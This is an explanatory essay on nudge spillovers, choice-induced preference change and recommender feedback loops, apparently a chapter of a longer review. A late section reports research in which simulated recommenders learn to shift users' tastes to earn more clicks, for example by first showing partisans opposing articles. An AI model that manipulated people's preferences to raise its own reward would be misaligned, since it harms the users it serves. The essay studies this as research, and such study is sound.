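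In the spring of 2022, 2,775 English meat-eaters chose a dish from an imaginary restaurant's online menu. Half of them had first read that the share of British people who had given up meat rose by more than 50% between 2008 and 2019. All participants had a one in a hundred chance of winning a £20 voucher, and they could later choose to donate up to £10 of it to an environmental charity. The message raised vegetarian choices by 6.7 percentage points. It had almost no effect on donations. The share of people who gave anything rose by 0.8 points, well within the range of chance.

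To explain that 0.8, Picard and Banerjee needed to know how ordering a vegetarian dish affects donations, so they also varied the menu at random. Someone who worries about the climate is more likely both to order lentils and to donate, so comparing people who ordered lentils with people who ordered beef would not isolate the effect of the order. Half the participants first saw a "chef's selection" of mostly vegetarian dishes and half saw one of mostly meat dishes, and anyone could click through to the full list. The vegetarian selection raised vegetarian orders by 11.5 percentage points, and their estimates imply that it raised the share of donors by about 4.1 points. If the selection affected donations only by changing what people ordered, each extra vegetarian order raised the chance of a donation by 4.1/11.5, or about 36 points.

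The message's total effect on donations then splits into two parts:

total effect = (effect of message on orders × effect of an order on donating) + direct effect of message

0.008 ≈ (0.067 × 0.357) − 0.016

On these figures, the message raised donations by about 2.4 points through its effect on vegetarian orders and lowered them by 1.6 points directly. Neither effect differs reliably from zero, and the confidence interval for the 36-point estimate runs from under 1 to 71. The calculation also assumes that seeing a page of vegetarian dishes did not remind people of the environment. Picard and Banerjee think such a reminder unlikely but cannot rule it out.

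Picard and Banerjee did find a negative spillover in one subgroup. An algorithm predicted which participants were already trying to make their diets more climate-friendly. Among them, the message raised vegetarian orders by about 11 points but cut the average donation by 87 pence, from around £5.10. Picard and Banerjee suggest that the message felt like social pressure, and that people made less effort once the pressure was gone. The result held with other algorithms, but the analysis was exploratory and had rather too few participants, and the algorithm was only 1.8 times better than guesswork at classifying people.

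The chef's selection is more like a recommender than the message is, because it puts some options first without telling people what others do or approve of. Any spillover from reordering a feed without explanation would presumably also come through what people then watch. The experiment's estimate of spillover through changed behaviour is positive but far too imprecise to rely on.

### How to measure a spillover

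To measure a spillover, a researcher has to randomise the push, check that it changed the first behaviour, and then record the other behaviour in everyone, including the people who ignored the push. Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers is not enough. If the students in Ruth's class who watch the most films also miss the most lessons, a bad month at work could explain both the viewing and the absences.

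Detecting a spillover takes a very large trial when few people respond to the nudge, because the effect is averaged over the whole group. In the menu experiment, an effect of 36 points on each person who switched dishes came to only 2.4 points across the group. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take nearly 7,000 people in each group, and Picard and Banerjee had about 1,400. The average nudge from an American government unit changes what 1.4% of people do. If each of those people became 10 points less likely to do something else that about half the population does, detecting the change would take roughly two million people per group.

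The choice of outcome also matters. The environmental studies showed that intentions are a poor substitute for behaviour, and early behaviour can also be a poor guide to later results. *Semblance of Success in Nudging Consumers* (Adams, Guttman-Kenney and colleagues, 2024) describes a credit-card nudge that changed how people enrolled and some immediate results, but not the economic outcome that policymakers cared about. Naming the outcomes in advance also helps, because a team that checks twenty unrelated behaviours should expect about one to look significant by chance.

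Asking about a behaviour can change it. Dolan and Galizzi cite a study in which households that answered health surveys more often had more chlorine in their stored drinking water a year later. Researchers can avoid this problem when a behaviour leaves an electronic record, because they don't have to ask about it.

Ferguson and colleagues included only experiments that measured both behaviours in the same session, because anything that happened in between might confuse the result. This is sensible for testing a theory about moral self-image, but a claim about how a life changes depends on what happens in the weeks between. Dolan and Galizzi complained in 2015 that most of the evidence covered short periods and stayed within one domain, such as health or the environment, and that almost nobody had directly compared the strength of different spillovers.

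### From recycling to screens

Licensing and consistency both depend on an act reflecting on a person's character, as recycling and giving to charity do. Most of what people do on a screen reflects on it much less. Ruth could watch forty films about motorbikes without feeling virtuous or guilty, so the experiments on moral behaviour give little reason to expect a spillover in either direction. They are more relevant to the few digital acts with a moral side, such as sharing an appeal for a charity. Dolan and Galizzi describe an experiment in which people who had donated their own earnings lied less afterwards, while people whose donation, like sharing an appeal, had cost them nothing lied more.

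Geiger and colleagues found that positive spillovers were most likely when an intervention gave people a reason and left them feeling the choice was theirs. A feed seldom includes a reason for its order. On this evidence, a fitness video at the top of a feed should do less for someone's diet than a doctor's explanation of why exercise matters.

In other respects the experiments may underestimate what a feed can do. Most of them measure what follows a single act, but Ruth watched films every night for months. Sorting the rubbish takes a minute or two and displaces almost nothing, whereas watching video for an hour leaves an hour less for other activities. A recommender can also lead someone from an interest in one subject to an interest in another through what it shows. The near-zero average for green behaviour is therefore weak evidence about spillovers that work through time and fatigue.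 The studies by Medina and Trachtman, in which people ran short of money or attention, are probably better guides.

A large platform could easily find two million people for each group of a trial, but it would record only what they did in the app, not whether they went to bed on time or turned up to a class on Tuesday. The attendance register at Ruth's language school shows who turned up, but it covers only one class and doesn't show what the students watched the night before.

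## Does acting differently change what people want?

By the summer Ruth likes motorbikes and cannot see why she ever wanted to learn Portuguese. Lost sleep and missed classes don't explain that by themselves, so her behaviour must also have changed what she wanted. Franklin and colleagues show this effect in their diagram as an arrow from behaviour to preference. Psychologists and economists have proposed at least four ways it could happen.

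Ruth may have inferred her tastes from her own behaviour. In *How Actions Create – Not Just Reveal – Preferences*, Ariely and Norton (2008) argue that people often have no settled preference, so they infer what they like from their past behaviour, much as they would infer a stranger's tastes from his. Ruth remembers watching a lot of films about motorbikes and concludes that she must like motorbikes, forgetting that the films were at the top of the feed and that she was too tired to scroll further. Psychologists call this kind of inference self-perception. Ariely and Norton call the result "self-herding", because a first act that was largely due to chance becomes a precedent for later ones.

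Another possibility is cognitive dissonance, which Leon Festinger described in 1957 as the discomfort of holding conflicting thoughts. Ruth thinks of herself as serious about Portuguese, yet she spends her evenings on carburettors. Since she can't take back the evenings, she can ease the discomfort by deciding that Portuguese never mattered much. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell someone else that a boring task was enjoyable. Those paid a small sum later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid a large one, supposedly because they had less of an excuse for lying.

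Alternatively, Ruth may have come to like motorbikes because they became familiar. In 1968 Robert Zajonc showed people made-up words, Chinese-like characters and photographs of faces up to 25 times each, and they gave better ratings to the ones they had seen more often. Dozens of later experiments also found this "mere exposure" effect, although a 2017 meta-analysis by Matthew Montoya and colleagues found that liking eventually falls with further repetition. The effect does not require Ruth to choose or do anything, so a feed that keeps showing her engines could make her like them more even if she never opened a film.

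Finally, she may have formed a habit, which psychologists usually define as a learned link between a situation and an act, such as picking up the phone at eleven o'clock. Economists use "habit formation" more broadly, for any case in which doing more of something today leads a person to do more of it later. That includes cases where the person has come to enjoy it more, so we can't tell from an economist's finding of habit formation alone whether anyone's tastes have changed.

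### Brehm's free-choice experiment

For half a century, Jack Brehm's 1956 experiment was the standard evidence that choosing something makes people like it more. Participants rated a set of household goods, such as a toaster and a lamp, chose one of two goods to keep, and then rated everything again. On average, they rated the good they had chosen higher than before and the one they had turned down lower, a change researchers called the "spreading of alternatives". The usual explanation was dissonance. Someone who picks the toaster gives up the lamp's good points, and can feel better about that by thinking less of the lamp.

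Hundreds of people repeated the procedure with art prints, holidays and jobs before anyone noticed a basic problem with it. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that ratings of the chosen and rejected options will move apart even if nobody's preferences change. The proof assumes only that ratings and choices both reflect preferences to some extent and that ratings contain some error, which hardly anyone would dispute.

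For example, suppose Ruth's liking for any film is fixed at either 4 or 6 on a ten-point scale, with half of the films at each level. Each time she rates a film, her rating is one point too high or one point too low, with equal chances. A researcher picks two films that she rated 5. Each could be a 6 that she underrated or a 4 that she overrated. Ruth then chooses the film she really likes more, or tosses a coin if she likes them equally.

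| Her real liking for the two films | Share of such pairs | Average second rating of the chosen film | Average second rating of the rejected film |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | One half | 6 | 4 |
| 6 and 6 | One quarter | 6 | 6 |
| 4 and 4 | One quarter | 4 | 4 |
| All pairs | | 5.5 | 4.5 |

She rated both films 5 at the start, and after the choice her ratings are a full point apart, even though her liking for every film has not changed. The choice only showed the researcher which film she had probably underrated.

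The same mistake can be made with choices instead of ratings. Chen and Risen discuss an experiment in which four-year-olds seemed to like three kinds of sticker, A, B and C, equally. Children who had picked A over B then chose between B and C, and only 37% took B. Because this was below 50%, the researchers concluded that turning B down had made the children like it less. But three orders of preference are consistent with picking A over B (ABC, ACB and CAB), and C beats B in two of them. If the children's preferences had not changed, about a third of them should have taken B.

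Adding a control group that rated everything twice without choosing did not solve the problem. About a quarter of participants typically choose the item they had ranked lower, and researchers often dropped them from the choosing group. They could not drop the equivalent people from the control group, who had never made a choice. *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm* (Izuma and Murayama, 2013) also reports a simulation of the experiment with fixed preferences and noisy ratings. The simulated ratings of chosen and rejected items moved further apart after hard choices than after easy ones, a pattern that dissonance theory predicts and that many researchers had taken as evidence for it.

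### What is left after the correction

Chen and Risen corrected for the problem by changing the order of the steps. Eighty students ranked fifteen art prints. Half then chose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth and ranked all the prints again, as in Brehm's design. The other half ranked the prints twice before choosing. The chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places in the first group. In the second group, they moved apart by 1.75 places before the students had made the choice or knew they would be asked to. In a second experiment, with 100 students who were guaranteed the print they picked, the figures were 1.94 and 0.94. Choosing might have caused that difference of about one place, which just missed statistical significance.

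Izuma and Murayama combined four experiments that had dealt with the objection and found an average effect of 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier meta-analysis of uncorrected studies. In *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021) pooled 43 corrected studies with 2,191 participants and found an average effect of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign of publication bias. So choosing does seem to change how much people say they like things. However, the studies averaged only about 51 participants each, and the evidence for nudges also looked stronger before large trials became available.

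An effect of 0.40 is modest in everyday terms. In Chen and Risen's second experiment, it would be about one place out of fifteen. For example, the chosen print might rise half a place and the rejected one fall half a place. That could reverse a close decision between two prints, but it would not turn someone who loves Monet into someone who can't stand him. Ruth's change of heart about Portuguese was closer to a change that large.

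One of the corrected designs is closer to a recommender than the others. Tali Sharot and colleagues told people that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen too quickly to see and asked them to pick one. The screen actually showed meaningless strings of letters, so the picks could not reflect people's tastes. Afterwards, people gave higher ratings to the destinations they believed they had picked. When a computer openly made the selection, their ratings did not change. If the same holds for feeds, a film that starts by itself should change Ruth's tastes less than one she taps on, although after a few weeks she may not remember which films she chose.

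Most of these experiments measured liking again within minutes or hours. Sharot and colleagues also retested some participants three years later and reported that the change had lasted. Izuma and Murayama doubt that it did, for two reasons. Participants made the control choices three years after the first ratings, so those choices may have been noisier than choices made on the same day. Sharot and colleagues also did not report a significant difference in the key comparison, between the real and control conditions at three years.

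### Choices that cost money

Economists also object that people lose nothing by giving an inaccurate rating. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) used real money and tested whether people would later choose what they had chosen before.

To control what people chose first without deceiving them, the researchers made the first choice obvious. One lottery paid £4.70 with a 32% chance and £1.50 otherwise. Half of the participants saw lotteries like this next to a slightly worse version, for example one with a top prize of £4.50, and almost all chose the original. The other half saw the same lotteries next to a slightly better version and turned them down. Everyone then chose between each original lottery and a new one that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse, such as one that paid £3.70 with a 38% chance and £1.70 otherwise. If choosing something makes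 people like it more, the first half should have picked the original lotteries more often than the second half.

People who had earlier chosen the original lotteries picked them about as often as people who had earlier rejected them, on average 6.05 times out of eight compared with 6.02. A separate group that had never seen the lotteries before picked them 6.06 times, so there was no sign that mere exposure had an effect either. The analysis covered 586 people and excluded 132 who had taken an obviously worse lottery at least once. Alós-Ferrer and Granic's estimates imply that having chosen a lottery before changed the chance of choosing it again by between minus three and plus four percentage points.

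This is good evidence against the idea that choosing something automatically makes it more attractive, but much weaker evidence against dissonance or self-perception. Someone who turns down £4.50 for £4.70 gives up nothing he might regret, and learns nothing about himself except that he prefers more money to less. Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out that they did not test choices with a trade-off. Tastes in films and hobbies are also vaguer than tastes in lotteries with printed odds, and vague preferences are the ones Ariely and Norton expect behaviour to shape.

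### Arguing for higher tuition fees

In dissonance researchers' second standard experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. The researchers tell some participants that they are free to refuse, and simply instruct the others to write. According to most versions of the theory, only those who were free to refuse should change their minds, since the others can blame the experimenter. In a well-known example from 1983, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found a very large effect size of 2.40, with ten people in each group.

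Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues repeated the experiment with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Most of the students were given five minutes to think of arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university, supposedly for a committee considering the increase. One group was told that taking part was "completely up to you", and another was told to begin. A third group, also free to refuse, wrote on a neutral topic, which other policies a future committee should look at.

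The students who could refuse did feel freer, rating their freedom at 6.5 on a nine-point scale, against 4.4 for those told to write. But this made no difference to their opinions. Support for higher fees, also on a nine-point scale, was 2.60 among those free to refuse, 2.66 among those told to write and 2.14 in the neutral group. The writers were still firmly against higher fees after the essay, but writing in favour of them had moved opinion by about half a point, an effect size of 0.26, whether or not the writers had a choice.

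The result is worst for later theories of dissonance in which free choice is essential because people must feel responsible for an act before they change their attitude to fit it. It fits Festinger's original theory better, since that required only an inconsistency. Willem Sleegers, one of the study's lead authors, told the Association for Psychological Science that the difference from the neutral essay "tends to support the core hypothesis" (*Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*). However, another finding by Vaidis and colleagues fits Festinger's theory badly. Students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable than those who wrote the neutral essay, but among those free to refuse, the most uncomfortable were the least favourable to higher fees afterwards. If people had changed their minds to relieve the discomfort, one might have expected the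 reverse.

Self-perception theory does not explain the result well either. A student told to write the essay has an obvious explanation for writing it, so she should infer less about her own views from it than a student who volunteered. The simplest explanation may be that the students persuaded themselves. Anyone who spends five minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees will probably come up with one or two good ones. In that case, their beliefs about fees changed, but what they wanted from a university could have stayed the same.

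Several dissonance researchers objected to the replication, and the replication team responded in a commentary, *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). The best objection was that the students under instruction still felt fairly free, so both groups may have experienced dissonance. The team agreed that these students felt freer than participants in most earlier studies, but found nine earlier studies that reported support for the theory even though the equivalent group had felt freer still. They also looked up the sample sizes in 104 earlier experiments of this kind, which averaged about 17 people per group. Detecting a typical effect in social psychology takes about 86 per group, and none of the 104 had that many.

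Sleegers and colleagues claim to have shown that one of dissonance theory's main experiments is unreliable, not to have refuted the theory. Critics had also suggested that a short unrelated task before the essay might have prevented the effect. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people outside laboratories are nearly always in the middle of something, such as washing dishes or feeding a baby, so an effect this fragile would rarely occur in ordinary life. The replication asked for opinions straight after the essay, so nobody knows whether the half-point difference lasted until the evening.

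### Gyms and phones

Economists have studied effects over weeks by paying people to do something and then stopping the payments. The best-known example is Gary Charness and Uri Gneezy's *Incentives to Exercise* (2009). They paid some American students $25 to visit the university gym once, and paid others a further $100 to go eight more times over the following month. In the weeks after the payments stopped, students paid for the extra visits went more often than those paid for only one. All of the increase came from people who had not gone regularly before.

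Later tests found weaker lasting effects. Dan Acland and Matthew Levy tried a similar scheme at another university and also found that students kept going after the payments ended, but most of the increase had disappeared after the winter holiday. Heather Royer, Mark Stehr and Justin Sydnor paid workers at a large American company to use its gym for a month, and the payments had only a small lasting effect. The effect was larger, and detectable several years later, for workers who could also stake their own money on continuing. In 2021 Katherine Milkman and colleagues published a test of 54 four-week programmes on about 61,000 members of a gym chain. Nearly half of the programmes increased visits while they were running, but only 8% of the 54 had a measurable effect afterwards.

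The winter holiday helps distinguish a love of exercise from a routine. Someone who has come to love exercise should still love it in January, but someone who goes because the gym is on the way back from a Tuesday lecture may stop when the lectures do. The students who stopped had probably acquired little more than a routine, though a month without exercise also makes the first visit back harder.

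A similar experiment with phones is more relevant to Ruth. In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tracked how long about 2,000 American adults spent on apps such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in 2020. They offered a random group money to cut down for three weeks. They also gave a random group an optional tool for setting daily limits on their own future use.

While the payments lasted, people who could earn them spent 56 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still spent 19 minutes a day less, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less. Allcott and colleagues conclude that social media is habit-forming in the economist's sense, and that people give this too little weight when deciding how much to use it.

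These figures give a rough value for *r*, the share of an effect that remains from one week to the next. If the effect fades at a steady rate, a fall from 19 to 12 minutes in three weeks means that about 86% remains each week and half is gone in four or five weeks. With the weekly push of 0.02 standard deviations assumed earlier, the total would settle at about 0.14 standard deviations, or between five and six extra minutes a night for Ruth. The estimate is fragile because it relies on two noisy numbers, and because the participants were using the apps less, while Ruth was using hers more. Their feeds also kept recommending things throughout, which may have brought them back to the apps sooner.

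The tool for setting limits tested whether people had trouble controlling their use, since people who simply enjoy an hour on Instagram have no reason to restrict themselves tomorrow. People who received the tool used the apps substantially less, which suggests that they expected to do more than they wanted and had trouble stopping. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to all of these results and estimated that people would use the apps 31% less if they had no such trouble. In *Digital addiction*, a 2026 policy brief, the same three economists put the share of use due to addiction at about a third. The figure depends on the model being right, and it is an average for Americans who agreed to have their phones monitored. If it is roughly correct, much of the use that a recommender records as liking happens because people have trouble stopping.

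### A new taste or only a habit?

The best evidence for a new taste comes from the corrected versions of Brehm's experiment, in which people's reported liking does change. But the change is small, it involves options they already liked about equally, and there is no good evidence that it lasts beyond the day. It also isn't certain that they enjoy the chosen item more. Ariely and Norton ask whether someone who once paid a lot for a wine enjoys it more the next time, or only remembers it as good and buys it again for that reason. They report that putting a higher price on a wine changed activity in brain areas linked to reward and memory, but not in those that process taste.

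The effects in the gym and phone experiments lasted for weeks, but the experiments measured what people did, not what they enjoyed. People paid to go to the gym may have become fitter, found a friend to go with or learned how the machines work, and any of these could keep them going without a change in taste. The gym effect faded over a holiday, which suggests that routine explains more of it than new enthusiasm does. Self-control problems suggest the same for phones, because using a phone despite wanting to stop is little evidence of a new preference for using it.

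Lasting changes of taste may still be common. People do come to love coffee, cricket or opera after years of contact with them, and no laboratory experiment has lasted that long. But a lasting change in what someone chooses may reveal a taste they already had. Some economists think that people learn their own tastes only by trying things, an idea they call preference discovery. Ruth had never seen a film about restoring a motorbike before October. Perhaps she would always have loved them, and the feed gave her the chance to discover it.

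Viewing records can't separate these possibilities, but an experiment could partly do so. A platform would promote motorbike films to a random half of the users who agreed to take part, then stop after several months. After a few weeks without the app, all participants would choose between a free evening at a motorbike workshop and a free evening class, on the same night and at the same distance from home. If those who had received the promotions chose the workshop more often than the others, habit would be an unlikely explanation, because the choice wouldn't involve the phone, the feed or the usual viewing time. The researchers would still have to ask how much people enjoyed the evening and whether they wanted to go again.

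## How does an algorithm that learns from its users prolong a nudge?

Each time Ruth opens the app, its recommender shows her some videos, logs what she does with them, updates its estimate of what she will watch, and uses the new estimate to choose the next videos. If a nudge gets her to watch two films about motorbikes, the recommender logs those viewings too, and may keep showing her such films after the nudge has ended.

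Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, describe how the cycle works on one of China's largest short-video platforms. When a user asks for more, software narrows billions of videos to several million candidates and gives each a score. The score combines predictions of how long she will watch the video and whether she will "like" or share it, weighted to suit the company's goals. The predictions depend on the video, on circumstances such as the time of day, and on an embedding (a long list of numbers that summarises her past behaviour). The 10 to 20 videos with the highest scores go to her phone, and her reactions to them alter the embedding.

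On some services, this cycle influences most of what people watch. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports that 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of Netflix viewing came from recommendations.

The system can adapt to its user quickly. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used automated accounts that behaved as if they had particular interests. Within the first 200 videos, TikTok typically began showing them many more that matched those interests, and as that share grew, the accounts came across fewer new topics. The bots had no tastes that could change, so the experiment measured only how a feed adapts to its user. The figures may also go out of date quickly, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) repeated earlier studies of this kind and found that many results were hard to reproduce and did not hold for long.

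### A model of the loop

Let *p* be Ruth's interest in motorbike films, measured as the share of her viewing that she would give them if every subject were equally easy to find. Let *e* be the share of her feed that they fill. Suppose that in each round, her interest moves a fraction *a* of the way towards what the feed shows her:

*p*(*t* + 1) = *p*(*t*) + *a*(*e*(*t*) − *p*(*t*))

The feed also responds to her interest, with *e* = *k* · *p*, up to a maximum of 1. If *k* is 1, the feed matches her interest. It shows her more motorbikes than that if *k* is above 1, and fewer if *k* is below 1. Together, the two rules multiply her interest by 1 + *a*(*k* − 1) in every round until *e* reaches 1.

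In the table, *a* is 0.1 and Ruth's interest starts at 0.10. The last column covers a case in which a brief promotion raised her starting interest to 0.12 and then ended. It shows how much of those two extra points remains after a year of weekly rounds. All these values are invented, and nobody has measured *a* or *k* for a real feed.

| How the feed responds | Ruth's interest after 52 rounds without the promotion | What remains of the promotion's 0.02 after 52 rounds |
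|---|---|---|
| It doesn't: motorbikes always fill 10% of the feed | 0.10 | Almost nothing |
| *k* = 0.9 | About 0.06 | 0.012 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| *k* = 1.2 | About 0.28 | 0.056 |

With *k* at 1.2, Ruth's interest nearly triples in a year even though nobody has promoted anything. But a loop can prolong a nudge without making her interest grow on its own. In a fixed feed, half of the promotion's effect is gone in under seven rounds. With *k* at 0.9, losing half takes 69 rounds, even though this feed shows her too few motorbike films and her interest is slowly declining. In the earlier model of repeated nudges, the share *r* of an effect that survives from one round to the next rises from 0.90 to 0.99, because the feed adapts to all of Ruth's interest, including what the promotion added.

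A system that ranks videos by predicted interest and shows only the top of the list can easily have a *k* above 1, since a small lead in predicted interest can translate into most of the places shown. Rules that force some variety into the feed lower *k*, and users' own choices can lower it too. *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems* (2023) simulated users who chose from a list of suggestions according to their own tastes. Most of them got little out of niche and extreme material and passed over it, so the system came to recommend it less. A user who clicked blindly on whatever came up would instead drift towards that material.

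Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, analysed a version of the loop with many kinds of content. They assumed that users come to like items that suit them slightly more than the system predicted, and other items slightly less. Under this assumption, they proved that the system's estimate of a user never settles and becomes more extreme with every update. In their simulations, the chance that a user would like an item moved towards one or zero.

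The proof holds only if people drift in this way. Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week experiment on Facebook, with about 37,000 users in each group. They cut the scores of mildly sexual videos by 90% for people whose feeds had contained a lot of them. Those people saw fewer such videos and interacted with Facebook's content up to 2% more, which suggests that the loop had been giving them more of these videos than suited them. The experiment did not measure whether their tastes had changed, so it did not test the proof's assumption.

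Data from real TikTok users give some reason to doubt that a single interest usually grows without limit. *Counting How the Seconds Count* (2025) found that as people kept using the app, it recommended less popular, more specialised videos, and they spent more time on it. A few topics took up much of their viewing over short periods, but these topics kept changing, so people watched a much broader range over longer periods. Ruth's months-long interest in motorbikes may therefore be unusual, although a series of shorter interests would keep her up just as late.

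Most research on the whole loop still relies on simulation. Field studies observe real people, but usually for short periods and under the platform's rules, while simulations can run for as long as researchers like but depend on the assumptions built into them (*The Diversity Paradox revisited*, 2026). *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) repeatedly retrained recommenders on the choices of simulated users, each played by a language model. These users are more lifelike than an equation, but the researchers designed them to update their preferences after each interaction, so drift was again an assumption. Under other assumptions, drift can largely disappear. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) shows that users who know a feed is influencing them can limit the change in their opinions by consuming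 less of it.

### Drift that improves the score

In the model above, the system gains nothing by changing Ruth, and her interest drifts as a side effect. Stuart Russell, by contrast, worried that a system would learn to change people because doing so increased its reward.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks scores better if its users become easier to predict. This can happen without anyone changing their mind, if people with unusual tastes leave. For example, an app might predict its users better after a year because the few who used it to learn Portuguese have deleted it.

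An incentive of this kind can exist without affecting what a system learns. In one of Krueger and colleagues' tests, a program repeatedly chose between two actions. One earned it half a point more immediately but lowered its score in the next round by a full point. Its training counted only the present round, so it should have taken the half point every time, and under ordinary training it did. The researchers then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the surviving programs gave up the half point, because copies that did so often had higher scores when they were compared. The goal was still to score well in the present round, but the new training method favoured programs that gave up points now to score more later.

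They found something similar in a simulated news service. With the second training method, the recommender became accurate sooner, and its users' interests changed faster and further. Within a few hundred rounds, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation assumed that reading about a subject increases interest in it, so it shows what a recommender might exploit if this is true of real people.

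Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied reinforcement learning, a method that explicitly takes later rewards into account. Their recommender offered simulated users 30 political articles in a row and earned a point for each click. One left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The simulation assumed that seeing articles from the other side made partisans more likely to click on articles from their own. The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session identifying each user's politics. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half showed them left-wing ones, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed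 centrists, whose tastes it could not shift, what they already liked.

Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits "user tampering" if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected what users want. By this definition, a feed that changes Ruth's tastes by accident is not tampering with her. The experiment had only five kinds of user and three sources of news, and a crude strategy of guessing for ten rounds and then sticking to the most popular source got about as many clicks as the recommender did. Manipulation therefore gained the recommender few extra clicks, but it learned to manipulate users each time the researchers retrained it.

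None of this is evidence that a commercial recommender has learned to change people for later gain. But some companies now reward their systems for later behaviour. The Netflix paper describes a recommender that optimises for plays and thumbs-up ratings as stand-ins for whether people will keep subscribing. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes software in use at Pinterest that rewards recommendations leading to deeper sessions and to new uses of the site beyond a person's established interests. Such a system would get the same reward whether it gave people new interests that brought them back or found interests they already had.

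Removing the incentive would not necessarily stop the drift in preferences. In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021) warn that even a system that considers only immediate rewards can systematically shift preferences in undesirable ways.

### The sleep reminders

The best field evidence that a loop can prolong a nudge comes from a campaign that was supposed to reduce use of an app. Luo and colleagues studied a Chinese platform with more than 400 million daily users, who spend an average of 1.8 hours a day on it. In spring 2022, the platform asked 28 celebrities to record friendly videos of less than thirty seconds telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

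From 29 April to 6 May, the platform raised the scores of these videos for a random 10% of its users between one and five in the morning. The boost stopped for each user once a reminder had appeared in their feed, so each user got at most one boosted video. An average user's feed contains about 400 videos a day. Luo and colleagues analysed 100,000 users who were eligible for the boost and 100,000 who were not.

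During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group eligible for the boost. Total use was 2.18% higher, or a little over two minutes a day for an average user. Luo and colleagues then followed both groups for eight more weeks. The table gives their weekly estimates, which for the campaign week are slightly lower than the daily estimates.

| Period | Late-night use | Total use |
|---|---|---|
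| Campaign week | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| Week 1 afterwards | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| Week 3 | +6.0% | +1.0% |
| Week 6 | +4.8% | +0.9% |
| Week 8 | +3.6% | No clear difference |

The effect on late-night use was clear in every week, but the effect on total use was only just distinguishable from chance in several of the weeks after the campaign. In weeks seven and eight it was no longer distinguishable from chance, though the estimates were still slightly above zero.

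About half of the late-night effect disappeared when the boost ended. The rest shrank by roughly a tenth each week from week one to week eight, so *r* is about 0.9. This is a little higher than the 86% estimated from the payments for using phones less, and it comes from a nudge inside a recommender. If each week's nudge added 0.02 standard deviations, as assumed earlier, Ruth's total would settle at about eight extra minutes a night at this rate.

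These averages include many people who never saw a reminder. Only 18.5% of the eligible group had one in their feed, compared with 2.3% of the others, who could still come across one without a boost. If the boost affected only people who saw a reminder because of it, their late-night use must have risen by about 93% of the average for ordinary users. The rise must have been smaller relative to their own starting level, which must have been well above that average. They were all on the app after one in the morning, and about a third of the sample never were.

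The change also spread to other subjects. Luo and colleagues sorted the videos into 38 categories and found that games, anime and sport took up more of the eligible group's feeds during the campaign and afterwards, while books, cars and news took up less. The shifts were small. In the eight weeks after the campaign, games rose from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%. Time spent on live broadcasts, which the boosted feed did not include, did not change.

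### Why did the effect last?

Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed a demand that the recommender had missed. If a system underestimates how much a user likes celebrity videos, it shows her few of them. Her behaviour then provides little evidence that the estimate is wrong, so the error can persist indefinitely. The campaign interrupted this cycle by showing people something the system would otherwise have left out, which Luo and colleagues call "forced exploration".

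In their model, a person's real interest in a subject is *θ*, the system's estimate of it is *m*, and *w* is the weight that new evidence receives. On average,

new *m* = (1 − *w*) · old *m* + *w* · *θ*

The company changes what it recommends only if its estimate moves by more than some threshold, because every change has costs. Suppose a user's real interest in celebrity videos is 30%, the company's estimate is 10%, and the threshold is five percentage points. Ordinary viewing includes so few of these videos that *w* is only 0.1, so the estimate moves to 12% and the recommendations stay the same. If a boosted video raises *w* to 0.5, the estimate moves to 20% and the recommendations change. She then watches more because the feed suits her better, even though her real interest has stayed at 30%.

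The main alternative explanation is that the clips worked as advertisements. A familiar actor in a friendly mood might make people want more videos of actors, or more of the app in general, and the effects of advertising can last for weeks. To distinguish the two explanations, Luo and colleagues compared what the system recommended with how people responded. Recommendations increased most in the categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see. People also became more likely to watch what the app showed them, but this increase was spread across nearly all categories and had no clear connection with celebrity. Luo and colleagues argue that advertising would have made people keener on celebrity-related videos in particular. They also note that the clips had no effect on live broadcast viewing, which should have risen if people had grown fonder of the whole app.

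This makes advertising less likely to be the full explanation, as they say, but it doesn't rule out a change in what people wanted. A recommender responds to behaviour, so if people had come to want more games, they would have watched more of them and the system would have recommended more. An increase in recommendations could therefore begin with the system or with its users.

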